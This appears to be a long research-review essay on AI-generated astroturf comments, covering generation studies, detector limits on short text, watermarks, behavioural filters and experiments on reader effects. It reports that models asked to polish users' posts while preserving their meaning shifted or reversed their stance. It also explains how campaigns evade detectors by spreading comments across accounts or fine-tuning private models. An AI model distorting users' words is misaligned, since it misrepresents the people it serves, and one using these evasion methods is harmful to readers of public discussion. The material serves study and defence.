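A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the sender was real, since some offices may answer nearly everything. Kreps and Kriner assumed that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message, which is reasonable but hard to check. Some recipients noticed mistakes, such as a letter that introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Later studies, including a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, have also shown generated comments to unsuspecting readers.

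### How a chosen sentiment enters the text

An attacker needs comments that sound human and push the intended sentiment. The simplest way to control the sentiment is to give the model examples. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave GPT-3 a handful of tweets denying climate change, and the model wrote more. Of the six disinformation tasks in CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation*, this was the one GPT-3 did best with little human help. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* explains that the model was more likely to make a mistake in a longer text, such as referring to "Mayor Trump" in a news article.

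The CSET researchers got their best results when a person checked the output and adjusted the prompt. The share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that humans had selected from GPT-3's output, according to CSET's summary. Breaking Defense reports a smaller effect, a 50% increase relative to a control group. Because the text blended in well, CSET advised defenders to look for fake accounts instead of working out who or what had written each message.

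Newer models can generate comments without being given examples. Dawkins and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the topic and stance of a real tweet in a short description, then told each model to write a casual tweet based on it. Someone running a campaign could write the description directly and change the stance from "against" to "in favour".

### Imitating the partisans of 2016

Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, told GPT-4 to reply as specific Reddit users would. They took threads from two forums of the 2016 US election, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, and selected 387 users from the first and 100 from the second who had also posted in 2015. They removed a user's comment from a thread and showed GPT-4 the discussion up to that point, along with the user's comments from 2015. In two other versions, they replaced the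 real history with a single invented comment that either praised or attacked the forum's candidate. The baseline version included no user history.

GPT-4 generated agreement more readily than dissent. Over half of its comments praised the candidate when the invented history did, but fewer than 30% attacked the candidate when the history did. With real histories, it generated almost no hostile comments, although 22.3% of the histories in the Trump forum and 11.0% in the Clinton forum were hostile to the candidate. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that this comes from GPT-4's training as a helpful assistant, and that dissent may be harder because it usually requires a counter-argument.

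The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable because GPT-4 itself classified the comments and the invented Trump histories don't fit the period. The supporter wants Trump "back" and the opponent complains about his time in office, but the threads predate his first term. GPT-4 may have had trouble reconciling the two. The reluctance also doesn't seem to apply to all language models. In CSET's trials, GPT-3, which had less training as an assistant, was easier to steer with extreme headlines than with neutral ones.

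Cirulli and colleagues call the real and generated comments indistinguishable by manual inspection. They looked through random samples themselves, without a panel of readers or a score, so this is much weaker evidence than the tests above. Their conclusion is still plausible. In the Trump forum, real sentences averaged 18.0 words or word pieces, compared with 17.7 for those GPT-4 generated from real histories, and articles such as "the" were about equally common in both. Most of the real comments were also neutral about the candidate, so a bland reply would not have stood out.

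Software could still separate real comments from generated ones. Cirulli and colleagues used an embedding model, which turned each comment into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar content. When they plotted the results, real and generated comments formed separate clusters. They then averaged the numbers across each user's comments and trained a simple classifier on 80% of the users. It correctly identified 98–99% of the real users among the rest.

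Averaging each user's comments probably explains much of the software's advantage over human readers. The measurements for a single comment depend heavily on its topic, but averaging many comments cancels much of that variation and leaves the writer's persistent habits. If comments vary independently, the random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of their number. Users in the Trump forum had about 14 comments each, which reduces it nearly fourfold, and those in the Clinton forum had about 52, which reduces it about sevenfold. Averaging can't help with an account that posts only once. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples produced by the same model with the same prompts, which a moderator facing an unknown campaign would not have.

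### Rewriting what people wrote themselves

A discussion can also shift toward one side when every account belongs to a real person. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with a language model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models similar tasks on 13 contested topics, either polishing real tweets or turning arguments into posts. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. A set of five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

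In one tweet, a feminist joked wryly about apparently being ugly for wanting a better world for everyone. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration of being "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965. The score measures how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, not how strongly the writer supports the cause. But the new version loses the joke, and a reader would probably take its author for a more earnest campaigner.

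When Google's Gemma 3 12B polished tweets, it pushed them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed them towards "against". Most of the other models showed similar patterns. Some rewrites reversed the tweet's stance, as when Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" into one tagged "#ProChoice". On feminism, Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the opposing tweets into supporting ones, but under 1% of the supporting tweets into opposing ones. For gpt-5.6-luna, a newer OpenAI model, the figures were 19% and 1%. Of the tweet topics, the classifiers were least accurate on feminism, at 82%, so some of these reversals may be scoring errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main estimates because a user would be unlikely to publish a rewrite that reversed their stance.

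Whoever writes a model's instructions can choose which way it leans. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints to Gemma's instructions, its lean in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. They also found that a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain posts backed up anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they removed a guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary".

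To estimate the effect on collective opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they see around them:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions, as edited by the AI

Here λ is stubbornness, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, editing moves every opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point that the AI favours. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

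(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.40 and each AI edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. One round of editing raises the average by 0.04. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9 and the average settles at about 0.48. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average settles at about 0.59, so a population that leaned against now leans in favour. The effect grows because people respond to edited posts, and the AI then edits their responses.

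Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using the edits they had measured from Gemma. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority. They conclude that small biases in editing can grow as they spread through a network and move collective opinion in the same direction.

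That prediction comes from a simulation in which people accept every edit and never tire of the style. Real users might reject edits that misrepresent them, and Tsirtsis and colleagues want a large study on an actual platform to test this. If the prediction is even partly right, removing fake accounts wouldn't help, because a real person approved each post.

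## Tests of software filters on short comments

A moderator facing a new campaign rarely has the labelled examples and long comment histories that Cirulli and colleagues had, and often has to judge a single comment of perhaps ten words.

### How a detector scores a comment

A text detector estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. The simplest kind splits a comment into tokens and uses a second language model to calculate the probability of each token, given the ones before it. After "Can't wait to see the", for example, the second model might give "movie" a probability of 5% and "bill" 0.5%. The detector then averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. Generated text usually scores higher than human text, because models tend to produce high-probability words, while people often choose words that a model would give a low probability.

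An unusual topic also lowers the score, whoever wrote the comment. Binoculars, a detector that appears in many recent tests, allows for this by using two related models. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) explains that Binoculars measures how surprising the comment's words are to one model, then divides by how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

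Researchers call these detectors "zero-shot" because nobody trains them on labelled examples. Developers train other detectors on thousands of texts labelled human or generated, adjusting each detector until its scores separate the two.

Either kind of detector produces a score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold for flagging a comment. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human comments wrongly flagged, but it also catches fewer generated ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

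### Why ten words are rarely enough

Each word of a comment gives a detector a little evidence about whether a model wrote it. Suppose each word of a generated comment adds 0.05 units of log-evidence that a model wrote it. Ten words add 0.5 units, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6, while two hundred words add 10 units, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If 5% of a site's comments are generated, the estimated chance that a comment is generated rises from 5% to about 5.5% for a two-word comment such as "Poor shopkeepers", 8% for a ten-word comment, and 99.9% for a two-hundred-word comment.

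Real words are less regular. Some count towards a human author and some towards a machine, and the average settles down only as the text gets longer. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a threshold that somebody set on long texts. If human writing has the same average score at every length, the false positive rate at a length of n tokens is

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

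where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is how many standard deviations the threshold lay above the human average at that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

In tests of the Binoculars detector, a threshold set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29% of them at ten tokens. Short human passages scored lower than long ones on the plain average of log-probabilities, so a threshold set the same way for that measure flagged only 1% of human passages at ten tokens, but it missed more generated ones.

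Setting a separate threshold for each length limits false positives, but it doesn't make up for how little evidence a short text contains. Janga and Zhan used this method on human passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and on versions generated by two small open models. These are the shares of generated passages the detectors caught when they wrongly flagged about 5% of human ones.

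| Length in tokens | Binoculars | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At ten tokens, the detector based on average log-probability flagged generated passages slightly less often than human ones. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of generated passages. They suggest that a detector should return "not enough text" when it can't reach a required catch rate at a given length. If that rate were 80%, none of the detectors they tested would give a verdict at 200 tokens or below.

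Substack has adopted a cruder version of that rule. In July 2026 it began letting readers scan posts, comments and replies with a commercial detector called Pangram. According to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026), the scan runs only when a user requests it and the text is longer than 100 words. The hostile comments quoted from the Mill Street thread are all too short to be scanned.

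### A limit on every detector, and a reply

Better engineering can help detectors extract more information from each word, but only up to a point. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit that applies to any detector. It depends on the total variation distance, T, between human and machine writing. T is the largest difference, across all sets of possible comments, between the probability that a human comment falls into the set and the probability that a generated one does. One such set is all comments containing an exclamation mark. T is 0 if people and the model write identically, and 1 if they never write the same comment.

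A detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a set of comments that it will flag, so its catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most T. It follows that

AUC ≤ ½ + T − T²/2

If T, the total variation distance between human and generated text, is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of human comments can catch at most 11% of generated ones. Sadasivan and colleagues expect T to shrink as models improve. They add that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group, such as the regulars of one forum.

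In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. The distance between collections of texts grows with their size, and for independent texts it approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of texts needed for a given AUC grows roughly with 1/T². A detector therefore needs about four times as many texts if a better model halves the distance, but some number will be enough unless the model writes exactly as people do.

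In one experiment, a simple word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.73 when given one passage and 0.97 when given two. GPT-2 wrote the generated passages, so the improvement would probably be smaller with text from a current model. The theory also requires more texts for detection when they depend on each other, and an account that repeats the same few phrases about one subject supplies less new evidence with each comment.

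### Pooling an account's comments

A limit on what one comment can reveal therefore matters much less when an account has posted many comments. With the invented figures above, twenty ten-word comments provide 200 words of evidence, enough to multiply the odds by 22,000.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on Twitter bots whose own messages had revealed them to be bots. One classifier had an AUC of 0.72 on single messages. Averaging its scores over 20 messages from each account raised the AUC to about 0.97. These bots were relatively easy to spot and predate the best current models, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors may struggle against more advanced bots.

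An attacker can defeat pooling by posting the twenty comments from twenty accounts. Each account then provides only ten words, so the odds for each rise by a factor of only 1.6, and the site has no reason, based on wording alone, to combine the evidence across accounts. At ten cents per account, this costs the attacker about $2 instead of ten cents. Pooling therefore works best against operators who reuse accounts, and an injection into a single local thread needs very few accounts.

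### Results on posts and replies

Trained detectors do much better than zero-shot ones on short text. Trokhymovych and colleagues had two models imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, then trained classifiers on some of the imitations and tested them on others. The table gives the AUC for single messages.

| Length in characters | Binoculars | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
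| Under 50 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 50–150 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Over 150 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

*SPADE* (2026), which tests another detector, also found that trained detectors held up better than zero-shot ones as texts got shorter. Its explanation is that zero-shot scores were not designed to separate human from machine writing, so they need much more text to become reliable. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a classifier trained on 25-character snippets of academic writing had an AUC of 0.87. Academic prose is more uniform than forum comments, but the result shows that a few words can carry some evidence of whether a machine wrote them.

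Trained detectors are weakest on unfamiliar text. The best classifier in the table had an AUC of 0.97 on imitations like those it was trained on, but only 0.71 on single messages from the Twitter bots. It also did slightly worse on text from the larger of the two models.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models write like real social media users, using software instead of the Turing test's human judge. They used 20 real replies from each of 250 X users, 492 Reddit users from the forum r/politics, and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote one-sentence replies in each user's style. The researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies and tested it on replies it had not seen.

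When a model had only a description of the user, the classifier distinguished its replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. After the researchers adjusted the set-up to make the replies look more human, accuracy fell to 70–80%. This is still well above the 61% accuracy of people in a study by Bouleimen and colleagues, which used pairs of Reddit conversations. The larger of two related models was no more human-like than the smaller one. Toxicity and average word length were among the features that distinguished the models' replies, and some emotional differences also remained.

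Pagan and colleagues also found that the replies that looked most human were less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. This is a serious problem for social scientists who want to simulate those users. It matters much less to someone trying to push a sentiment, who needs plausible complaints whether or not a particular person would have made them.

Their classifier had the advantage of being trained on output from the same model it was tested on. Dawkins and colleagues used their tweets on contested topics to test detection without that advantage. When a classifier was trained on tweets from the same model it was tested on, it identified ordinary GPT-4o tweets with 99.9% accuracy and fine-tuned GPT-4o tweets with 71.6%. When they trained it on ordinary GPT-4o tweets and tested it on the fine-tuned ones, its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. GPTZero, a commercial detector,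 was 94.5% accurate on the ordinary GPT-4o tweets and 49.4% accurate on the fine-tuned ones.

By Sadasivan's reasoning, 71.6% accuracy on an even mix means that the total variation distance (T) between the fine-tuned tweets and human ones was at least 0.43, so the two were far from identical. The detectors had not learned to recognize the differences. A site's detectors are likely to have the same problem when a campaign uses a private model.

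In Pagan's tests, fine-tuning mostly helped models already trained as chat assistants to evade detection, and it made some other models easier to detect. Dawkins and colleagues used only assistant models, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Pagan's. Fine-tuning may therefore mainly remove the assistant's style.

Commercial detectors have produced the most encouraging results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on texts that included product and restaurant reviews. The product reviews averaged about 80 words. Pangram wrongly flagged under 1% of the human-written reviews and missed at most 2% of the reviews generated by each of four language models. GPTZero missed up to 7%. Pangram also remained largely accurate on passages under 50 words, for which Jabarian and Imas considered the other two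 detectors unsuitable.

These rates somewhat overstate the filters' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each kind of text after seeing the scores. For Pangram, which scores text from 0 to 1, the best threshold was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A site that copied a threshold from one kind of text to another could get very different error rates.

Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the same three products on passages of about 500 words from newer models. The detectors caught at least 99% of the text written from plain instructions, but missed 10–18% when the model imitated a particular author. On blog posts, Pangram missed 4% of the imitations and Originality.ai missed 19%. Comments are far shorter than these passages, so detectors have less text to analyze.

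### When most flags are wrong

A filter with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags if the base rate, the share of all comments that are generated, is low enough. For example, if 500 of 10,000 comments are generated, a filter that catches 90% of generated comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones will flag 450 generated comments and 190 human ones, so about 30% of its flags will be wrong. If generated comments were rarer, that share would be higher.

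| Base rate | Generated comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 30% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 5% |

When fewer than about 2.2% of comments are generated, this filter flags more human comments than generated ones. Many detectors do worse on short text. At 50 tokens, Binoculars caught about 22% of generated passages and wrongly flagged about 5% of human ones. If 5% of 10,000 comments were generated, those rates would produce 108 correct flags and 475 wrong ones. A classifier that is right 75% of the time on both kinds, which is in the middle of Pagan's range, would produce 375 correct flags and 2,375 wrong ones.

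A stricter threshold would reduce wrongful flags. Cui and colleagues argue that web platforms need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, because a wrongly flagged person may lose a review, an account or trust in the platform. At that setting, their detector caught 55.5% of generated texts. The test included news, reviews and Reddit posts, many of them hundreds of tokens long. In the 5% example, the detector would rightly flag about 278 comments, wrongly flag about 10 and leave 222 generated comments up. Another trained detector caught 83%, but Cui and colleagues could not rule out a false positive rate above 1% in every section of the site.

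A filter that is too unreliable to judge individual comments can still help estimate how much of a thread is generated. The filter in the table flags 6.4% of comments when 5% are generated. A moderator who knows that it flags 90% of generated comments and 2% of human ones can recover the 5% by subtracting 2% from 6.4% and dividing by 0.88, the difference between the two rates. But if the filter flags 4% of human comments on that site, the same 6.4% means that only 2.8% are generated.

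Average error rates can hide large differences between kinds of writing. In Janga and Zhan's tests at 50 tokens, a single threshold on the average log-probability wrongly flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news.

People writing in a second language may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, since they tend to use common words and standard sentence patterns, which a measuring model rates as probable. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors in which one labelled nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as generated. The detectors rarely misclassified native speakers' texts. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) found the evidence of bias insufficient at the time but said such a bias would be unsurprising.

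The detection company Turnitin later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most comments are shorter than that. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's.

Results depend heavily on the choice of detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, each with a non-native writer's manuscript and a version polished by a native-speaking editor. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. A site therefore has to test its detector on its own users' writing to know who will be affected by its errors.

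A person whose writing is wrongly flagged can do little to disprove it, because a text detector gives only a score, while a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source. 404 Media reported that after Substack launched its scans, the ghostwriter Alice Lemee told followers that a single false accusation could tarnish a writer's reputation "almost irreversibly". Even a correct flag on the nurse's comment would be misleading, because the account in it is honest.

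### Watermarks

A developer can make detection easier by building a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into everything its model writes. In a common scheme, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. Their share should be clearly higher in watermarked writing than in human writing, where it should be roughly what is expected by chance.

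Watermark detectors have an advantage over other detectors because their false positive rate can be calculated from probability theory, without a sample of human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test on text roughly as long as a news passage, in which the scheme caught 99.8% of watermarked text with a false positive rate of 1%.

Watermarks remain difficult to detect in short comments. If half the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermarked model picks green 80% of the time, 200 tokens will include about 160 green ones. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the watermark is clearly detectable. Ten tokens will include about eight green ones, but a person would use eight or more by chance 5.5% of the time. Stock phrases make detection harder still, because often only one word fits and the model has little freedom to choose a green one.

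Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle to watermarking. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major models include them, since an attacker can otherwise use one that doesn't. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls how it picks each word and can leave the watermark out. Rewording can also weaken a watermark. An attacker who works out the pattern can write text by hand that carries it, so that a developer's model appears to have generated the text.

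A developer could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and let sites search for matches. This would require storing users' conversations, which would put their privacy at serious risk, and it would miss text from models that people run themselves.

### Filters that ignore the wording

Sites can also look at how comments arrive. Kingsbury, on the site aphyr, describes social networks checking the reputation of network addresses, identifying the browser or app behind an account, and looking for statistical links between accounts. These methods work equally well on comments of any length, and they can detect a campaign like Druking's that fakes clicks without writing anything. Such signals exposed the generated responses to a British consultation on vaping.

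Every one of these signals also fits some honest people.

| Signal | Pattern that suggests injection | Honest people who fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Many comments arrive within minutes | Readers who all followed the same popular link |
| Network address | Many accounts share an address or use rented servers | Students, office workers and people using privacy services |
| Account age | Accounts appear just before a dispute | Residents who join because of the dispute |
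| Coordination | The same accounts keep taking the same side in the same threads | Members of a real campaign group |

Combining signals helps because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. The wording of the ten-word comment discussed earlier raised its chance of being generated from 5% to 8%. Suppose every generated comment on the site belongs to a campaign, where brand-new accounts are eight times as common as among genuine commenters and shared network addresses are twenty times as common. If the comment has both features and all three signals are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 264, which raises the chance from 5% to 93%. Real signals overlap, so the true figure would be lower. For example, an advocacy group meeting in a library could trigger several at once.

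Behavioural signals can also make pooling possible again, because they can suggest which accounts belong together. The attacker had relied mainly on nobody knowing this. If ten new accounts post in the same thread from one address, the site has a reason to examine their comments together. Ten comments of ten words each contain 100 words, which multiply the odds by about 150 in the invented example.

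Trokhymovych and colleagues are less optimistic and regard older tools based on account details and network analysis as ineffective against sophisticated bots that use language models. But outside researchers usually see only public information, such as posting rates and followers, and platforms are making even that harder to get. Platforms can also see addresses and devices, so their filters may work better than published tests suggest, although outsiders can't easily check. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that combining their text scores with posting patterns and network data would improve detection, and they want a human to review any punishment.

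A patient operator can avoid the cruder signals by spending more time and money on accounts, but having to do so makes the attack more expensive, which is also the aim of identity checks and posting limits. An employee who praises their firm's product just once leaves almost no pattern to find.

Small sites have the least data for detecting automated comments. Kingsbury isn't sure how to adapt the large networks' defences to blogs, email or decentralised and privacy-oriented networks. An account may appear on a blog only once, while a large platform can compare each account with millions of others. Collecting more data on a blog's readers would reduce their privacy and might not reveal any pattern.

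## Experiments on how comments change readers' judgments

If readers and filters both miss most short generated comments, the harm depends on how the comments affect readers. Comments can change what readers think others believe, what they believe themselves, or how they rate an article or its source. A reader of the Mill Street thread, for example, might conclude that the town opposes the plan, turn against it personally, or think less of the newspaper that reported it. A comment can have one of these effects without the others.

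Most of the experiments used comments written by people. Readers can barely tell these from generated comments, so generated comments with similar wording should have similar effects.

### One early vote

Experiments on votes come closest to the third outcome, because voters rate a text, not its subject. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave randomly selected new comments one fake vote immediately after posting, then tracked how real users voted.

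Most of the 101,281 comments in the experiment served as the comparison group, although MIT News describes them all as manipulated. According to Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 received a fake upvote and 1,942 a fake downvote, about 6% of the total. UPI (2013) reported that users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and cast 308,515 votes on them.

The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote also attracted more downvotes, but other users corrected it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out. Fake upvotes led to higher scores for comments on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

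A fake vote could affect later votes by changing people's opinions of the comment or by attracting different voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that it attracted different voters. The same kinds of users voted, but a larger share of their votes were upvotes. So at least part of the effect came from people judging the comment differently, although the experiment didn't measure whether they came to agree with it.

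Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got nearly the opposite result for comments.

| | Muchnik and colleagues | Glenski and Weninger |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the experiment | 101,281 | 96,486 |
| How the site ordered comments | By time | Mainly by votes |
| Average final score after a fake upvote | 25% higher | No significant change |
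| Average final score after a fake downvote | No significant change | 37.4% lower |

The order of the comments probably explains some of the difference. A vote on the first site changed the number beside a comment but not its position. On Reddit, a downvote also moves a comment down the page, and in a long thread the comment can drop out of the 200 shown by default. Few readers then have a chance to counter the downvote with an upvote.

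Glenski and Weninger's comment data also has a flaw. Their program was supposed to assign upvotes, downvotes and no vote equally often, and for posts the three groups are almost the same size. But 35,704 comments got an upvote and only 28,952 got no vote, a gap far too large to be chance. If some comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with their votes, the averages could be off in either direction. Although the average score barely changed after an upvote, tests comparing the full distribution of scores did find a difference, so it would be too strong to say that upvotes had no effect.

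Both experiments suggest that one well-timed vote can help an attacker a lot. On Reddit, the effect on comments weakened when the vote came half an hour or an hour late. A campaign like Druking's, which averaged about 74 clicks per comment, may have used many more than it needed. On a site that sorts by votes, downvoting genuine comments may also be more effective than upvoting fake ones, and one early downvote might be enough to bury a comment like the question about parking permits.

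### Two comments under a post

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested the effect of written comments by showing 3,868 Americans three Facebook posts supporting Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. One group saw no comments, another saw two supportive comments under each post, and a third saw two opposing ones. The comments came from real Facebook users, and most took a position without giving a reason, as "Who asked for this?" does.

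Opposing comments shifted an index of attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. They also made participants less likely to donate. Of those who saw no comments, 73% pledged part of a possible $100 lottery prize to the organisation, compared with about 68% of those who saw opposing comments. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations.

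The index combines readers' own beliefs with their rating of the source. It includes how favourably people view the organisation, how important they consider issues such as education, their opinions of Black Americans and their willingness to discuss politics with each side. The clearest effects of the six short comments were a lower opinion of the organisation, slightly less importance given to fairness in education, and less willingness to talk to conservatives. There is no sign that the comments changed anyone's basic views about race.

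The random assignment also looks slightly odd. Each group should have had about 1,290 people, but the groups ranged from 1,189 to 1,392. Equal assignment would produce such an imbalance only about once in 3,000 tries. Donati and Song note that the groups differed in size from the start and had similar measured characteristics, so the imbalance may be harmless.

In a field experiment, the researchers also advertised one of the posts to about 1.05 million Facebook users, with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Opposing comments raised the rate of reactions, comments and shares by 43% from a starting rate of 0.020%. In a group of about 265,000 people, that increase amounts to only roughly 24 extra actions.

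Most of this extra activity supported the post. In the spiral-of-silence simulations, hostile comments discourage the other side from speaking, but here they seem to have prompted some supporters to respond. This only partly tests the theory, because clicking "like" takes less courage than writing a comment. Donati and Song also hid all new comments from other users, so those comments couldn't prompt further responses.

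Facebook hides comments on advertisements until a user clicks, and only about 0.3% of the people reached did so. Survey participants saw the comments without having to click. The 0.12 figure therefore applies to people who read the comments, and the average effect on everyone who scrolls past such a post must be far smaller. A forum that shows every comment by default is closer to the survey's conditions, as is a post that people care about, since 86% of participants said they read comments on social media at least sometimes.

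### What readers think others believe

Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested whether astroturfing changes how readers perceive public opinion. They used pro-Russian comments on subjects such as the manipulation of the 2016 US election. According to the University of Passau's summary, just a few such comments can bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction.

A second experiment, reported in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021), exposed 2,353 people to pro-Russian comments and measured their own opinions and how certain they were of them. The comments appeared under invented Facebook news teasers, according to EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation. Each teaser had only two comments, yet they could change readers' political opinions.

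Donati and Song's survey only partly supports one possible explanation for these results, that comments change what people think others believe and people then conform. The survey asked participants to guess how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality, and paid them up to $1 for accuracy. Opposing comments made Democrats think that progressive views were less common. The change was smaller and not significant among Republicans, and there was none among independents. Yet donations fell among Republicans as well as Democrats, so something besides perceived opinion must have affected them.

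But their question may have missed part of the effect, because it was about other participants in a paid survey, while the comments came from Facebook. A reader could decide that Facebook users are hostile to racial justice without changing their estimate of the survey participants' views. A better test for the Mill Street thread would be to ask readers how the town would vote.

Even genuine comments can give readers the wrong impression of an audience's views. To collect material, Donati and Song first advertised their posts to about 135,000 people. In strongly Republican areas, about 1.3% of people reached left a comment, and fewer than a quarter of those comments were supportive. About 7.5% clicked a reaction, and more than nine in ten of those reactions were a "like", "love" or "care". A reader would have inferred a hostile audience from the comments but a friendly one from the reactions.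 Neither the people who commented nor those who reacted were a representative sample, because Facebook was showing the posts to people it expected to respond.

### Rude comments and an apparent null result

In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues tested whether the tone of comments affects how readers judge a technology's risks. They had 1,183 Americans read the same blog post about nanosilver, an antibacterial material made of tiny silver particles, with either civil or rude comments under it. Rudeness did not significantly change how risky readers thought the technology was on average, but it widened the gap in perceived risk between those who already supported nanotechnology and those who didn't.

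That experiment measured readers' own view of the risk. Being rude would have gained little for an attacker who wanted to move all readers in one direction, but it would have worked better for one who wanted to start a quarrel. Opposing comments also don't seem to need a hostile tone to have an effect. In Donati and Song's field experiment, the opposing comments were on average no more toxic than the supportive ones, and leaving out the most toxic examples did not change the results.

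Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found much smaller changes in opinion. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each topic. The overall spread of opinion hardly changed, and many people did not change their view at all.

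This result is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. Participants read comments that leaned in favour, comments that leaned against, or a balanced set. If each group moved towards what it had read, the changes would largely cancel out in the combined figures. The experiment also had no group that read no comments, so it can't separate the effect of the comments from that of answering the same question twice.

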